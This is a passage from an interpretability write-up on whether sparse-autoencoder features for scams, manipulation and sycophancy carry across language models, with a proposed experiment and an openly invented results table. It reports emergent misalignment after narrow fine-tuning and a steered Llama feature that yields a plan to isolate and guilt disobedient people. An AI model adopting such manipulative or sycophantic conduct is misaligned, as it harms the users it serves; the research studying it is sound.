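A learned map can also translate features between models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a map of the form $\mathbf{x}^{B} \approx \mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}^{A} + \mathbf{c}$, which turns a direction $\mathbf{d}$ in model A into $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{d}$ in model B. They used it to move dictionaries between models of different sizes, and concluded that small and large models represent text in very similar ways. The same method could carry a scam feature from a small model into a large one, though nobody appears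 to have tried this.

Most of the evidence for universal features shows that different models have similar feature spaces. Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues that found this similarity, especially in the middle layers. As with different seeds, the models' dictionaries could still divide very similar spaces into different features.

### Misaligned personas in three models

One finding about bad behaviour has held up across model families. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied why training GPT-4o on examples of one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. They traced the effect to a few "misaligned persona" features, for traits such as toxicity and sarcasm, which the training had strengthened.

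Other researchers partly replicated this on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by training them on bad medical advice. They compared each model's average activation just before its reply, before and after this training. They took the 200 features, out of 131,072, whose directions were most similar to the difference, and chose ten that seemed relevant. Setting those ten to zero substantially reduced the rate of misaligned replies, and the replies stayed coherent.

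One of the ten in Llama, feature 16205 at layer 11, may be the closest thing to a manipulation feature that anyone has described in an open model. It fires on text about emotional manipulation, gaslighting and coercive relationships. In the published example, the researchers amplified it and asked Llama what it would do as ruler of the world. The output was a plan to isolate disobedient people and make them feel bad for disobeying. This mostly describes manipulation, so it doesn't show that the feature would make Llama manipulate a user.

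The Qwen features that the researchers describe in detail are about cruelty, fictional villains and sarcasm. A sarcasm feature also appeared in GPT-4o, but nobody has checked whether the two fire on the same texts. The replication is therefore better evidence for a general mechanism, in which narrow training strengthens features for bad characters, than for any particular feature being universal.

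Dictionaries trained on ordinary documents yielded far fewer relevant features than those whose training data included conversations. Fine-tuning on good medical advice strengthened many of the misalignment features, though less than fine-tuning on bad advice did. If a manipulation feature became stronger after fine-tuning, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model had become more manipulative.

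### Stable concepts and stable features

A concept is stable if every model's activations distinguish examples of it from similar examples of something else. A feature is stable if a matching feature appears in every dictionary, which can happen without the concept being stable, and vice versa.

Sycophancy is the best example of a stable concept in this area. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same relationship between praise, true agreement and false agreement in models from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.3-70B. They computed new difference-in-means directions for each model, so their result suggests that the distinction recurs across models but doesn't show whether each model's dictionary would contain a "sycophantic praise" feature.

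The best single feature for detecting spam in Gemma-2-9B had a label about text messaging. Other dictionaries might well contain a matching feature, but finding it there wouldn't make it a feature for fraud.

### How to track a scam feature across model sizes

Researchers could measure this with a model family that comes in several sizes, following much of the method Lim and colleagues used to compare three Pythia models. They trained dictionaries on the layer halfway through each model, using three seeds per model. Each dictionary was 16 times as wide as the model's activations and kept 64 features active per token.

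The researchers would run every model on the same matched pairs of scams and honest messages. For each dictionary, they would use half of the pairs to choose the features that best separate scams from honest messages, regardless of how those features are labeled. They would use the other half to correlate the chosen features across models. A linear probe on each model's raw activations would show whether the model distinguishes the scams at all.

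The comparison between seeds is essential. If two dictionaries for the same model don't share a scam feature, a mismatch between models says little about model size. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Probe AUC, small and large model | Best correlation between seeds | Best correlation between sizes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The concept and the feature are both stable |
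| 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.3 | The concept is stable, but the feature changes with size |
| 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The concept is stable, but the dictionaries are too unstable to compare |
| 0.60 and 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Only the larger model represents the distinction well |

In the second row, the feature may have split. The researchers could check by adding up the activations of several scam features in the larger model and correlating the total with the activation of the single feature in the smaller one. They should also steer with the matched features, since two features that fire on the same messages could still affect the model's output differently.

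Testing whether model size affects the features would require varying it separately from dictionary size. Lim and colleagues used twice as many dictionary features for their largest Pythia model as for their smallest, because the largest model's activations are twice as wide. If one scam feature in the smallest model corresponded to several in the largest, the larger dictionary could be the cause. Training a second dictionary for the largest model, with the same number of features as the smallest model's, would help separate the two effects.
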